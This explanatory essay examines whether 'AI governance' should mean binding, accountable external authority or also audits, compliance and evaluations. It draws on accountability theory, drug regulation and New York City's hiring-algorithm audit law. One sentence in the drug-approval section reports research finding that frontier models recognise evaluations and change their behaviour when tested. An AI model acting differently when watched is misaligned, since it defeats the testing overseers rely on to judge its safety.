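# What Counts as AI Governance: Binding External Authority or Audits, Compliance and Evaluations

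## What the dispute is about and the terms it uses

AI governance usually refers to efforts to steer how companies build artificial intelligence and how people use it. The term appears in laws, company policies, technical standards and many academic papers, but people disagree about what it covers. The broad definition includes every arrangement that steers how AI is built and used, including audits, standards, compliance programmes and the tests that outsiders run on models. Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Never compromise with vulnerabilities*, similarly write of "rules, practices, and technologies". Under the strict definition, AI governance exists only where an authority outside the developer can make binding decisions, including a refusal, and identifiable people answer for those decisions. Sawaf (2026), in *The Incoherence of Reflexive AI Governance*, holds a similar view and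 compares a company that governs itself to a football team that referees its own match. The developer is the company that trains a model and decides whether to release it. Much of the dispute concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

The definition people use affects whether they call a law, an agreement or a company policy adequate. If a country's developers volunteer for well-run tests, someone using the broad definition will say that its AI governance needs strengthening, while someone using the strict definition will say that it has none yet. Politicians faced the same choice at the mid-2026 meeting of the G7, a group of large democratic economies, where AI executives proposed that governments share some oversight duties with companies through a common framework for setting standards. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it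 enforceable* (2026) recommended accepting the offer on condition that government and civil society join the process and that the results be enforceable.

### A case to argue over

Suppose a developer has finished training a frontier model. An industry body assigns an auditor whom the developer cannot choose, pay or dismiss. For six weeks the auditor's staff see everything they ask to see, including the model's internals, the training records and the safety team's emails. Their report concludes that the model is unsafe. With modest effort, a user can get it to help plan an attack on a city's water supply, and the developer's advertised safeguards fail about a third of the time. The chief executive reads the report and releases the model the following Monday. No law forbids the release, the auditor has no power to block it, and she does not have to explain her decision to anyone outside the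 company.

One reader says that this model was governed, but badly. There was a standard, competent people compared the model with it, and the chief executive knew their findings when she decided to release it. Their report may still lead an insurer to raise its price, a customer to leave, or a court to treat the release as reckless. When a company's directors ignore good advice, people call the company badly governed, and hardly anyone concludes that it has no governance.

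Another reader answers that the audit was not governance, because the auditor described the model and the developer decided what to do with it. Without the audit, the model would still have been released on the same Monday. This reader can think the audit was well worth having and still object to calling it governance.

The disagreement is visible only because the auditor's verdict was bad. If the auditor had found the model safe, the developer would have released it after an outside judge approved, and the record would have looked the same as for a release under a licence. As long as every verdict is favourable, the record doesn't show whether the reviewer could have refused a release or only advised against it.

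### Checks, rules and permissions

An *audit* is a check of an organisation or system against stated criteria, ending in a reported finding. For example, an auditor might compare a developer's security practices with its published security policy and report that it kept seven of its nine commitments. ERA's *Audit*, a glossary entry from the European Union Agency for Railways, reproduces a definition from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) that calls an audit a "systematic and independent process" but allows an organisation to carry out its own. The criteria can also be the organisation's own, since ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026) allow for audits against internal policies as well as against the law. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of audits that look at how AI components work together in larger systems, found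 that most of them lacked an external, independent auditor. More than half of the documents did not specify the auditor's role, and over 66% of the audits were concepts or proposals.

In an *external evaluation*, people outside the company test a model or review the developer's safety case, which is its structured argument that the model is safe enough. Evaluators measure something, such as how often a model gives dangerous help, and auditors then compare the result with a criterion. *Audit Cards* (2025) therefore treats the evaluation as part of the audit, as the test that auditors run on the model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes both from verification, which means confirming that a specific claim is true, such as a developer's figure for the computing power it used in training. It also reports that government testers at the UK AI Security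 Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found safety problems in models before release, and that the developers then addressed them. Both readers of the invented case could cite this, one because the testing improved the models and the other because the developers chose to act on the results.

*Compliance* is the work of meeting stated requirements and keeping evidence of having met them. The requirements may come from a statute, a contract or the company's own rules. For example, a developer's staff comply with a legal reporting requirement when they log each serious incident before the deadline and file the logs where an inspector can find them.

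*Conformity assessment* is the procedure for showing, before sale, that a product meets legal requirements, as when a kettle manufacturer tests its kettles against safety rules. The EU's AI Act uses the term for checks against its requirements for "high-risk" AI systems (European Commission, *Article 3*). Either the maker or an outside body may do the assessment, depending on the product. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary for such checks, classifies them by who does them. A first-party check is done by the maker, a second-party check by someone with a user's interest in the product, and a third-party check by someone who is independent of the maker and has no user's interest. A check by an outside consultant working on the maker's behalf and under its control is still first-party.

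Standards differ on which of these labels fits a regulator. ISO/IEC lists regulators among the bodies that represent users, which makes their checks second-party, while ISO's auditing guidelines classify statutory audits as third-party. *External* is a plainer word for what matters in this dispute. A judge is external if the organisation being judged does not employ or control the judge and cannot replace them.

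A rule or decision is *binding* when someone can enforce it against the developer whether or not the developer agrees. A statute that fines companies for late incident reports is binding, but a company's promise to a government that it will report incidents is not. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, that host no frontier developer. Only 22 percent of the provisions it found on general-purpose AI were in binding law, and no jurisdiction outside the EU placed a binding evaluation duty on model developers. Almost none of the evaluation bodies in the sample had the power to act on their own findings.

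A *veto* is the power to prevent, halt or reverse a release or use. The AI Act uses *withdrawal* for measures to keep a system in the supply chain from reaching the market, and *recall* for getting back or disabling a system that organisations already have. Some binding rules contain no veto. For example, a law that makes a developer publish its test results binds the developer but gives no one the power to stop a release. A veto can also be non-binding, as when a company might promise an outside panel the final say on military sales and take the promise back a year later. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026), a paper on military AI, contrasts veto authority with mere visibility, which the auditor in the invented case had in full.

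Under a *licensing* regime, a developer may not release a model until an authority approves it, much as a drug company in the United States may not sell a new medicine until the Food and Drug Administration approves it. This reverses the default that applies when an authority has only a power to intervene, which is that a developer may release a model unless officials act. A slow or understaffed authority therefore holds models back under licensing but lets them through when it can only intervene.

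### Accountability

People use "accountable" as a word of praise, which makes it hard to use in other senses. Mark Bovens, a Dutch professor of public administration, proposed a narrower sense in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), which was about the institutions of the European Union. Several recent papers on AI have adopted it. He defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, the person or body to whom the actor must explain and justify their conduct. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The standard case is a minister before parliament. In AI, according to *No One to Blame* (2026), the actors include developers and the forums include regulatory bodies. *LAAF* (2026), which concerns applications of language models, makes the standards for judging the actor a separate element. This is useful where people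 still dispute what the standards should be, as they do for frontier models.

The definition excludes much of what people call accountability. A developer that posts a two-hundred-page safety report on its website is being transparent. Bovens treats transparency as at most a precondition for accountability, because no particular forum has to scrutinise the report and the developer need not reply to anyone. Control also differs from accountability. A government that steers a company by orders or subsidies has power over it, but the company is accountable only if it also has to explain itself.

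Scholars have disputed whether consequences belong in the definition of accountability. Bovens thinks they do, because without them an actor is only supplying information. He requires only that consequences be possible, and he counts informal ones, such as a ruined reputation. A veto can also be a consequence. The forum need not impose consequences itself. Many audit offices can expose waste but cannot order anyone to stop it, so they rely on parliament to press the minister, who presses the agency.

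Bovens also accepts that an actor may take on the duty to explain voluntarily, as in a voluntary audit. So a developer that invites auditors, answers their questions and has something to lose from a bad report could be accountable in his sense without any law requiring it to do so. The strict definition therefore requires more than accountability, and its supporters cannot justify it by citing Bovens alone.

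Being responsible for a decision differs from being answerable for it. The chief executive in the invented case is responsible for the release because she decided on it. She is not answerable to anyone outside her company, because no one outside it can demand her reasons and make her face consequences if they are poor. *We Need Accountability in Human-AI Agent Relationships* (2025) treats responsibility as a prerequisite of accountability, but not the reverse. Bovens's *Two Concepts of Accountability* draws a related distinction between accountability as a virtue, a quality of people who behave well, and accountability as a mechanism through which a forum can call someone to account. A conscientious developer may have the virtue without being subject to any such mechanism.

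In any large organisation, it can be difficult to find the person who should answer for a decision. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands. Many people contribute to a decision, and some of them have left before anyone sees that it was a mistake. A forum can respond by pursuing the organisation as a whole, for example by fining a developer, or by pursuing the person at the top, every member alike, or each individual for his or her own part. The strict definition requires identifiable people, so it favours pursuing individuals, and it applies to the authority as much as to the company. If a ministry blocks a model, someone must be able to find out who made that decision and question that person about it.

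### Three properties that come apart

"External", "binding" and "accountable" describe different properties, although people often use them as if each implied the others. For example, anonymous volunteers who test a chatbot and publish an alarming result are external to the developer, but nobody has to act on their findings. If they are wrong, nobody can hold them to account, because nobody knows who they are.

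Suppose a statute forbids a developer from releasing any model without the signature of its own safety officer. A court will enforce her refusal against the company, so her decision is binding. But the company appointed her and employs her, and the statute gives no one the right to ask for her reasons or penalise her for them.

In a different company, the head of research decides on every release and must then explain the decision to the board of directors, which questions him and can dismiss him. This arrangement meets all of Bovens's conditions, but no outsider takes part and nobody can enforce anything against the company itself.

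Real bodies tend to fit these terms less neatly. The Oversight Board reviews Meta's decisions about content on its platforms. According to a commentary in Just Security, the board's recommendations do not bind Meta, and Meta is the sole contributor to the trust that funds the board. In the commentary's assessment, this dependence has not compromised the board's independence.

### Four questions for every case

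*Is the judge outside the developer?* The judge is outside if the developer does not employ or control it and cannot replace it. The name on the report does not decide this, as the rule about consultants shows. An auditor who hopes for next year's contract is harder to classify than an employee.

Whoever makes the judgment may have a veto, or may only report and leave any action to somebody else, as with the audit offices that Bovens describes. When they only report, it matters who can act on the report and whether those people are free to do nothing.

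*Who answers for it, and to whom?* In the invented case, the auditor who made the judgment may have to defend the report to the industry body, but the chief executive who made the decision owes no outsider an explanation for setting the report aside. Answering this question means naming the actor, the forum the actor answers to, and the consequences that forum can bring about.

Assessments of AI differ in how much the assessor can learn beyond what the developer chooses to disclose. Brundage and colleagues observe that most outside assessments rely on public information and publicly available products. Developers who give more access usually do so through one-off contracts, and they can heavily influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. The paper proposes four levels of assurance, with auditors depending more heavily on what the company gives them at the lower levels and able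 to rule out significant deception at the highest. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues placed the best existing practice at the lowest level and judged the top two not yet feasible.

Neither definition depends on the answer to this last question. A licensing authority could be external, have the power to refuse a licence, and answer to parliament for every decision, yet know only what the developer had sent it about a model. If it approved a dangerous model, the reader with the strict definition would have to say that the authority had governed the model, though badly.

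## The arguments for a strict and for a broad definition

Sawaf, a researcher at the University of Edinburgh, bases his argument for the strict definition on the meaning of the verb "to govern". He thinks loose use of the word has let developers present their own safety work as governance, and that the label has hidden the lack of an outside judge. The strict definition also requires binding power and people who answer for decisions, and it is less clear that his argument supports those requirements.

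### Governing as refereeing

Sawaf defines governance as the exercise of authority, oversight and accountability. He treats governing as a relation, so whoever governs must be distinct from whatever they govern. He accepts that many activities can be self-directed. A self-driving car still carries its passengers, and a selfie is still a photograph. But he groups governing with refereeing, licensing, auditing and adjudication, which require authority from outside the party being judged. By this reasoning, a driver cannot license herself and a football team cannot referee itself.

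Sawaf argues that companies and professions that describe themselves as self-regulating usually aren't, because people outside the governed body do the judging and the institution works under external oversight. He also argues that a model checking its own answers against its own principles would not count as governance, even if it never missed a harmful answer, because nobody could confirm that the checks were sound. Any drift in the model's behaviour would also affect its checks.

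Sawaf then extends the charge to regulators. The EU's AI Act relies on what developers report about their models, and outside auditors depend on developers for access. The economist Roland Fryer has proposed that regulators offer AI companies a menu of regulatory burdens, designed so that honest disclosure is in their interest, but a company can escape the scheme by refusing to choose. Sawaf argues that all three arrangements depend entirely on the developer's cooperation. To show how little that cooperation can be relied on, he notes that no developer paused after the open letter of March 2023 asked for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models.

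From this he derives a test. He places threats on a spectrum, from harm to a single user, through deliberate misuse, to AI systems that take consequential actions no human has approved. A framework passes only if it is adequate at every point on the spectrum. He finds that no framework now in operation passes.

### How far the argument reaches

A licensing office can refuse an application and a referee can send a player off, but an auditor can be entirely independent of a company and have no power to stop it from doing anything. Since Sawaf's list includes auditing, his analogy supports the requirement that the judge be an outsider, which the auditor in the invented case would meet, but not the requirement of binding power.

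The argument also moves between two kinds of self-judgment, a model checking its own answers and a developer's safety team checking the model. The second is not strictly self-judgment, because a company is not its software, so the team's work could still count as governing the model under the rule that governing needs a distinct object. The rule does exclude a company governing its own conduct, including its decision to release a model. Sawaf's example, taken from a Wall Street Journal report, is OpenAI's plan to let ChatGPT produce adult content for users who pass an age check. Safety staff raised the alarm, but the company went ahead. In that account, the people who judged the plan were already somewhat separate from those who decided on it, but they had no power to stop it.

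Another difficulty is that his test measures whether an arrangement is adequate, and an inadequate arrangement may still be governance. If a country's fire code covers houses but not ships, the code has a serious gap, but the houses still have a fire code. Sawaf calls the test a criterion of efficacy, yet he concludes that a framework valid at only one position on the spectrum "is not governance". Dafoe (2019) separates the two questions in *AI Strategy, Policy, and Governance*, a set of slides from Oxford's Center for the Governance of AI. He defines governance descriptively as the processes by which people make and implement decisions, and normatively as a good set of such processes, which usually means effective, legitimate, inclusive and adaptive ones. An arrangement can therefore be governance in the descriptive sense even if it is terrible.

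Sawaf's remedy is a layer of software between a model and its users. The software would have to approve each request before it reached the model and each answer before it took effect. A body other than the model's operator would control it, governments would write its rules, and outsiders could inspect its decisions. He wants software because courts and auditors work at human speed, and a model can act thousands of times before an auditor begins a review.

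Such a layer would be external by design, and it could veto individual answers, though not the release of a model. It is less clear who would be accountable for it. Sawaf leaves open which bodies should run the layer and where their authority would come from, and says that these questions can wait until people accept the need for separation. But if the layer blocks a hospital's request and a patient suffers, a person who wrote the rule or runs the layer has to justify the decision to a parliamentary committee, because software cannot, and Sawaf does not yet specify who. The operator would also have to route its traffic through the layer, presumably because a law compels it, and Sawaf has already objected to laws that work through the developer. Finally, he excludes models that people run on their own machines, which he assigns to "software distribution and terms of use". A group planning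 an attack could use such a model, and his spectrum includes deliberate misuse.

### Drug approval as a precedent

The precedents Sawaf admires include courts, bank supervision, professional licensing and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). He says the FDA evaluates clinical-trial data directly and the manufacturer does not approve its own product. But the manufacturer usually pays for those trials, runs them and hands over the results. The FDA therefore relies on the cooperation of the company it judges, and if such reliance disqualifies a regulator, it seems to disqualify the FDA.

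A drug company that withholds its data from the regulator gets no approval and cannot sell the drug, while an AI developer that turns invited testers away can still release its model. Relying on cooperation is therefore a serious weakness when companies can refuse without consequence, but a much smaller one when refusing keeps their product off the market. Sawaf argues that a stricter AI Act would still reach models through the same reporting channel. The FDA uses a similar channel, but it can refuse approval, and its inspectors check parts of what companies report. *The necessity of AI audit standards boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2025) points out that the agency requires regular inspections of drug makers and that the results are public, whereas outsiders audit AI developers only occasionally.

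Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, examined how the same agency regulates medical devices that use AI. It had authorised more than 1,250 of these devices by early 2025. The agency reviews evidence before sale, publishes summaries of its decisions, holds public advisory meetings, and can order changes to a label or withdraw a device. Rost rates the regime strong on accountability and on the power to correct mistakes, but finds that the agency relies heavily on manufacturers' own reports once a device is on the market. Manufacturers of adaptive devices can specify in advance which changes they may make without a new review and which will trigger one. This procedure may interest anyone designing a licence for AI models, because developers update them often.

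Drug regulation is a weaker precedent for AI because models, unlike drugs, can detect that they are being tested. Rost cites research in which frontier models recognised evaluations with up to 80 percent accuracy, and notes that models adjust their behaviour when they do. Testers also cannot prove that a model lacks a dangerous capability, only that it has one. An authority with all the FDA's powers could still approve a dangerous model, as the US aviation regulator approved the Boeing 737 MAX.

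### The case for a veto

*Dial E for Ethical Enforcement*, which concerns the military use of AI research, provides the argument for binding power that the refereeing analogy lacks. It argues that ethics statements, impact assessments and responsible-AI codes produce much knowledge about risks but no authority to act on it. Responsibility is spread over researchers, universities, funders and procurement offices, so each can shift it to another. An institution that turns down military money loses out while less scrupulous competitors gain. A well-documented ethics review can also become a substitute for the change of decision it was supposed to produce.

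The proposed remedy is a protected veto over the transfer and deployment of research, but not over inquiry or publication. Predefined triggers would set it off, such as credible evidence of military integration or of surveillance aimed at marginalised groups. People from the communities most exposed to the harm would hold the authority and decide collectively, with appeals and protection against retaliation. Universities could set up veto committees and funders could attach conditions to grants without waiting for a treaty. A university's own committee would be internal, so the paper supports binding power but does not always require an outsider to hold it. Sawaf's analogy supports having an outsider, whose power need not be binding. A defender of the strict definition therefore needs both arguments, and a further one for accountability.

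An appendix turns the complaint into a toy model with default numbers. For shared responsibility, it assumes that *n* actors could each help to stop a harmful use. Each holds 1/*n* of the responsibility, and the chance that they coordinate is multiplied by 0.95 for every actor after the first. The enforceable fraction of responsibility is 0.95ⁿ⁻¹ / *n*, which is about 0.13 for the default chain of six actors.

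Next, competing institutions each choose a level of restraint *r* between 0 and 1. If the average restraint of an institution's rivals is *s*, its payoff with the default numbers is

0.8(1 − *r*)*s* + 0.3*r* − 0.6*r*²

The 0.8 term is the advantage an institution gains by holding back less, which is larger when its rivals hold back more. The 0.3 term is the prestige gained from restraint, and the 0.6 term is the loss from restraint. An institution's payoff is highest when 0.3 − 0.8*s* − 1.2*r* = 0, the point at which slightly more restraint would neither raise nor lower it. If all institutions are alike, *s* equals *r*, so *r* = 0.3 / (1.2 + 0.8) = 0.15. Without the competitive term, *r* would be 0.25, so competition reduces restraint by two fifths.

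Harm starts at 100. The fraction prevented is the level of ethics documentation multiplied by enforceability and by restraint. With complete documentation (1), enforceability of 0.13 and restraint of 0.15, that fraction is about 0.02, so harm falls only to about 98.

To represent a veto, the modellers set enforceability to 1 and restraint to the level the veto enforces. They assume both values rather than deriving them from the behaviour of anyone in the model. If they set restraint to 0.9, harm falls to 10 because of that choice. The table shows this and some other combinations under the same equations.

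| Arrangement | Documentation | Enforceability | Restraint | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six actors, no veto | 1 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 98 |
| One responsible actor, no veto | 1 | 1 | 0.15 | 85 |
| One responsible actor, prestige worth four times as much, no veto | 1 | 1 | 0.60 | 40 |
| Veto that enforces restraint of 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 0.90 | 10 |
| Veto with the default enforcement level | 1 | 1 | 0 | 100 |
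| Veto that enforces 0.9, no documentation | 0 | 1 | 0.90 | 100 |

The model's default enforcement level is zero, which represents a veto that nobody uses, and it leaves slightly more harm than the paperwork did. Supporters of a broad definition could also use the model. Giving one person all the responsibility raises enforceability to 1 without any veto, and if a bad public report reduced a company's prestige enough, restraint would rise as well. Because the three factors are multiplied together, even a strong veto prevents nothing when nobody has documented the risks. The parameter list includes a cost of enforced governance, but none of the equations uses it, and the model does not represent a veto holder who blocks something harmless.

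The model illustrates why competitors might show little voluntary restraint, but it gives no evidence that vetoes work. Whether they work depends on how often veto holders refuse and what information they base their refusals on. The paper itself warns of capture by hostile actors and calls for studies of real veto decisions.

### Governing without government

Political scientists used "governance" broadly long before anyone applied it to AI, partly because they wanted to describe situations where nobody was in command. R. A. W. Rhodes, in *The New Governance* (1996), counted at least six uses of the word and proposed reserving it for self-organising networks of organisations, which allocate resources and coordinate work alongside markets and hierarchies. He had in mind a British state that was handing over many of its functions. One of the six uses, corporate governance, is a difficulty for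 Sawaf because it covers the way directors oversee a company from within. He can reply that directors are separate from the managers they question, but he would then be accepting that separation inside a company can be enough.

James Rosenau, an American scholar of international relations, made a similar distinction in the early 1990s. In his account, government is backed by formal authority and police powers, while governance rests on shared goals and can work without any power to compel. He was writing about world politics, where states cooperate on many things although no government stands above them. Gerry Stoker's *Governance as theory* (2018, first published in 1998) notes that Anglo-American political theory uses "government" for the formal institutions of the state, which can make and enforce decisions. This is close to what the strict definition requires of AI governance. A political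 scientist of this school could tell Sawaf that he is describing government of AI rather than governance.

Writers on AI mostly adopted the broad sense. Allan Dafoe's 2018 research agenda, published by Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, describes the AI governance problem as one of devising global norms, policies and institutions. His chapter *AI Governance* (2022), in *The Oxford Handbook of AI Governance*, applies the term descriptively to whatever laws, institutions, policies and norms shape how companies build AI and people use it, and adds that governance is "much more than acts of governments". *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues, 2026) quotes another definition from the same handbook, that governance is the process by which "societal activity is organised, coordinated, steered, and managed". The paper itself adopts the definition in a United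 Nations report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, which covers any initiative that aims to address the challenges and risks AI poses to society. It also counts self-regulation as a form of regulation, alongside statutes and arrangements that states and companies share.

The definition is this broad because much of the influence on AI comes from people and organisations that cannot give orders. An insurer may refuse to cover a hospital that uses an untested diagnostic model. The organisers of a research conference may ask authors to describe how others could misuse their work. A large customer may write security terms into its contract, and engineers sometimes refuse an assignment. None of them can forbid a release, but any of them may lead a developer to change its plans, and a researcher who looked only for authorities would miss the reason for the change.

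Another argument for the broad definition is that it covers relations between rival states. No authority stands above the United States and China, so under the strict definition there could be no governance between them until somebody created one. Under the broad definition, a norm or a habit of notifying each other about dangerous tests would already count. Dafoe, who defines governance broadly, nevertheless thinks that strong global institutions may ultimately be necessary to avoid the greatest risks of great-power competition, and he calls building them a challenge without historical parallel.

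### What a broad definition excludes

If any initiative counts as AI governance, then so does a press release about responsible AI, and saying that a country has AI governance tells people very little. This complaint predates the debate about AI. Pattberg (2006), in *Global Governance*, called global governance a buzzword with no commonly accepted definition and said that the disagreement limited theory building. Sawaf cites the sociologist Claus Offe, who described governance as an "empty signifier".

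The complaint works better against the United Nations wording, which classifies an initiative by what it aims to do, than against Dafoe's, which requires that the norms and institutions actually shape how companies build and deploy AI. Dafoe's wording would exclude an audit programme that had never changed any developer's conduct. The reader who objected that the developer would have released the model on the same Monday without the audit could therefore accept Dafoe's broad definition and still object. A defender of the audit would have to show that the programme influences developers in general, as a speed limit influences drivers even though some ignore it.

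Fukuyama (2013), in *What Is Governance?*, offered a narrower definition, "a government's ability to make and enforce rules, and to deliver services". He thought that political scientists had paid too much attention to institutions that check power and too little to those that use it. His definition includes the enforceable rules that the strict side requires, but it deliberately leaves out democratic accountability, so an authoritarian regime can count as well governed. Fukuyama wanted to test whether democracy and good governance support each other, which is impossible if one is part of the definition of the other.

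A ministry that could block any AI model and answered to nobody would be governing in Fukuyama's sense, but not under the strict definition. His methodological point applies to AI as well. If accountability is part of what "AI governance" means, researchers need another term to ask whether accountable outside authorities govern AI better than unaccountable ones. Fukuyama's interest in capacity is also useful to the strict side, since an office with four employees and no engineers can do little with a legal power to refuse.

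According to Washington Monthly's *Fukuyama on Measuring Governance* (2013), a common theme in the replies to Fukuyama in the journal *Governance* was that he concentrated on governments and ignored governance by private actors. That objection has some force in AI, where private companies build the most capable models and write most of the rules for testing them.

Rost grades arrangements instead of admitting or excluding them, using six questions drawn from political theory. Are there public reasons that the people affected could accept (legitimacy)? Must someone explain decisions to a body that can impose consequences (accountability)? Can outsiders correct or halt the system (corrigibility, in his usage)? Can affected people contest decisions (non-domination)? Does authority lie at the lowest level that works (subsidiarity)? Would the arrangement hold up under stress (resilience)? He rates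 each answer strong, adequate, strained or failing.

The UK AI Security Institute tests frontier models by agreement with their developers. It gets "adequate" for accountability, because it publishes its work and parliament scrutinises it, and "failing" for corrigibility, because it cannot block a release. A single yes or no on whether it counts as governance would lose that information. Developers' voluntary commitments fail on legitimacy, accountability, non-domination and resilience.

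On corrigibility, however, Rost rates those voluntary commitments "strained", one grade above the institute, because developers can and sometimes do correct themselves. But his question was whether external mechanisms exist with enough authority to correct or halt a system, and by that standard the commitments should fail. He concedes that a reviewer could reasonably say so. Rost designed the scale and made all 36 ratings himself, and he offers the patterns as hypotheses for other raters to check.

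Grading does not settle what "governance" should cover. Rost uses the word broadly, calling all six of his cases governance arrangements, including the voluntary commitments with their four failures. But several of his questions cover requirements that supporters of a strict definition would recognise. A government that adopted his scale would still have to decide which failures it could tolerate, and whether a "strong" grade on legitimacy can make up for a "failing" grade on the power to halt.

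### Audits and safety-washing

Some people favour the strict definition mainly because they fear the harm that weak arrangements can do when they are called governance. Manheim and colleagues use the term safety-washing for checks that make a developer look safe without making its systems safer. They think internal audits easily become safety-washing when nobody outside has a say in which concerns the auditors examine. They write that it would be farcical for a business to refuse an external audit of its accounts because it had checked them itself.

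Manheim and colleagues think external auditors can do better, but only with credible standards and freedom to report failure. They describe developers who use audits as part of the development cycle, training away each problem as someone finds it. The finished model then appears safe, although a user may be able to bring back the dangerous behaviour with a clever prompt or a little retraining, and the public never learns about the problems. They want auditors to report a failure even when the company has fixed it before release. They would also treat it as a warning sign if a company had no record of problems caught by its own staff, since a responsible developer should have found some.

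They also hold that audits should supply facts and leave requirements to regulators and lawmakers. A financial audit that finds a company insolvent is still a successful audit. Similarly, an AI auditor may establish that a model can help with a certain kind of abuse, but somebody else must decide whether to permit it. The invented case divides the work this way, so the chief executive can do as she likes if no one has made a rule.

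Manheim and colleagues recommend a standing board that would keep audit standards up to date, independent of the industry but with its active participation. They worry that ordinary regulation adapts badly and turns into a static barrier. So people who agree with the strict side about safety-washing can still see better audits as the remedy.

### Is the dispute only about a word?

In *Verbal Disputes*, the philosopher David Chalmers calls a dispute verbal when it arises wholly because the parties disagree about the meaning of some expression. He discusses an example from William James in which a man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps the tree between them. Onlookers argue about whether the man goes round the squirrel. They agree about every movement and differ only about what "going round" means. Whether a dispute is verbal depends on the people as well as the sentence,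 because other speakers could argue over the same sentence and disagree about the facts.

He tests this by forbidding the disputed word and seeing what disagreement is left. Suppose the two readers of the invented case cannot use the words "governance", "governed" or "ungoverned". They agree about everything that happened, from the auditor's findings to the Monday release, so they have nothing left to argue about if they also agree about what ought to change.

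In practice, supporters of the strict and broad definitions may well disagree about more than the definition. One side may believe that bad publicity and higher insurance prices will make the next chief executive more careful, while the other expects her to act as the last one did. Evidence could settle that disagreement, since it is about how companies behave. They may also disagree about whether any official should have the power to stop a company from publishing software, which is a question of political values. Finally, they may disagree about how audits would affect later reform. A respected audit system could train the staff and build the public support that a later authority would need, or it could let legislators feel that they had dealt with the problem.

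Chalmers notes that verbal questions have practical consequences in law and contracts, and wherever a word carries approval or condemnation, as "torture" does. "Governance" carries mild approval. If a statute required every frontier developer to be "subject to AI governance", a court would have to decide whether an audit was enough. If a minister says that a country's models are governed, some people will be more reassured than if the minister says that outsiders test the models and companies decide what to do.

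This dispute fits well with what Plunkett and Sundell (2013), in *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms*, call metalinguistic negotiation, in which two speakers use a word in different senses and each recommends a way to use it, usually without saying so. They can sincerely disagree even though they mean different things by the word, because they disagree about which concept people ought to use. Sawaf is unusually open about doing this. He says that the looseness of "governance" has helped companies pass off self-supervision as something more, and he wants people to stop using the word that way.

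Teresa Marques objects in *What Metalinguistic Negotiations Can't Do* that negotiating over how to use a word is neither necessary nor sufficient for a genuine dispute about values. Two editors who care nothing about AI could negotiate over "governance" to keep a glossary consistent, and two legislators could fight bitterly over a power to block models without ever using the word. A recommendation about how to use "governance" has to rest on some view about what the world needs, and each side should defend its view.

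### One release and two bills

Suppose a legislator reads about the Monday release and has time to pass one bill. If she holds the strict definition, she concludes that an institution is missing. Her bill forbids the release of a frontier model until a new authority approves it. It names the official who signs each decision, lets the developer appeal, and requires the official to explain both refusals and approvals to a legislative committee. She spends most of her effort on the grounds for refusal, the deadlines and the budget for engineers.

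A legislator who uses the broad definition sees an audit that had too little effect and tries to strengthen it. Her bill makes the report public within a week and requires the auditors to describe problems that the developer has already fixed. A chief executive who releases a model against the auditors' advice must publish the reasons. The developer still cannot choose or pay its auditor. An experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India, provides evidence on this safeguard.

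The authority would do better in the invented case, because the auditors had found the danger and an official with their report could have refused approval. Under the audit bill, the chief executive could still release the model, but she would have to explain publicly why safeguards that fail a third of the time are good enough, and she might decide to wait.

The comparison changes if ordinary tests miss the danger. An authority that received only the developer's results would approve the model, and its approval might reassure customers who would otherwise have been careful. Auditors with six weeks, full access and a duty to publish might find the danger. A well-funded legislature could pass both bills and have the auditors report to the authority. If there is time to pass only one, a legislator who dismisses the audit bill because it "isn't governance" may lose the authority bill in committee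 and end the session with neither.

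## New York City's hiring-algorithm law: compulsory audits with no pass mark

New York City has a law similar to the second legislator's audit bill. Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, forbids employers to use certain hiring software unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, describe it as the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. It binds the employers who use the software, not the companies that build it, partly because a city can regulate employers within its borders but not software companies based elsewhere.

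### What employers must do

The law applies to software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar techniques to score, rank or classify people who have applied for a job or are up for promotion. It covers early screening but not searching a database for people to invite to apply. The software must also "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, defined that phrase narrowly in its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023). An employer needs an audit only if it relies on the software's output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, such as a recruiter's. Of two employers that lease the same program, one may need an audit while the other does not because it gives interviews slightly more weight than the program's score.

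The law bars anyone who helped build, sell or use the software from auditing it, as well as anyone who works for the employer or the vendor or has a financial interest in either. But DCWP does not approve auditors. The employer or the vendor chooses one and can choose a different one next year, which gives the auditor a reason to please its client. The auditor therefore meets the law's definition of independence but is not fully external. The experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat suggests that such incentives affect what auditors report.

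Before using the software, the employer must post the date of the audit and a summary of the results on the jobs section of its website. At least ten business days ahead, it must also tell applicants who live in the city that it will use the software and what characteristics the software assesses. The notice must explain how to ask for another selection process, but the employer need not offer one. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, or at most $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation. Wright and colleagues point out that the law does not specify whether a violation means one program, one applicant or one job advertisement.

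### The impact ratio

The main figure in each audit is the *impact ratio*, a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. Suppose 200 women and 200 men apply for a job, and the software advances 40 of the women and 80 of the men. The selection rates are 20% and 40%, so the women's impact ratio is 0.5. Auditors must calculate the ratio by sex, by race and ethnicity, and for combinations such as Hispanic women. If the software scores applicants instead of selecting them, auditors replace the selection rate with the share of each group that scored above the median for all applicants.

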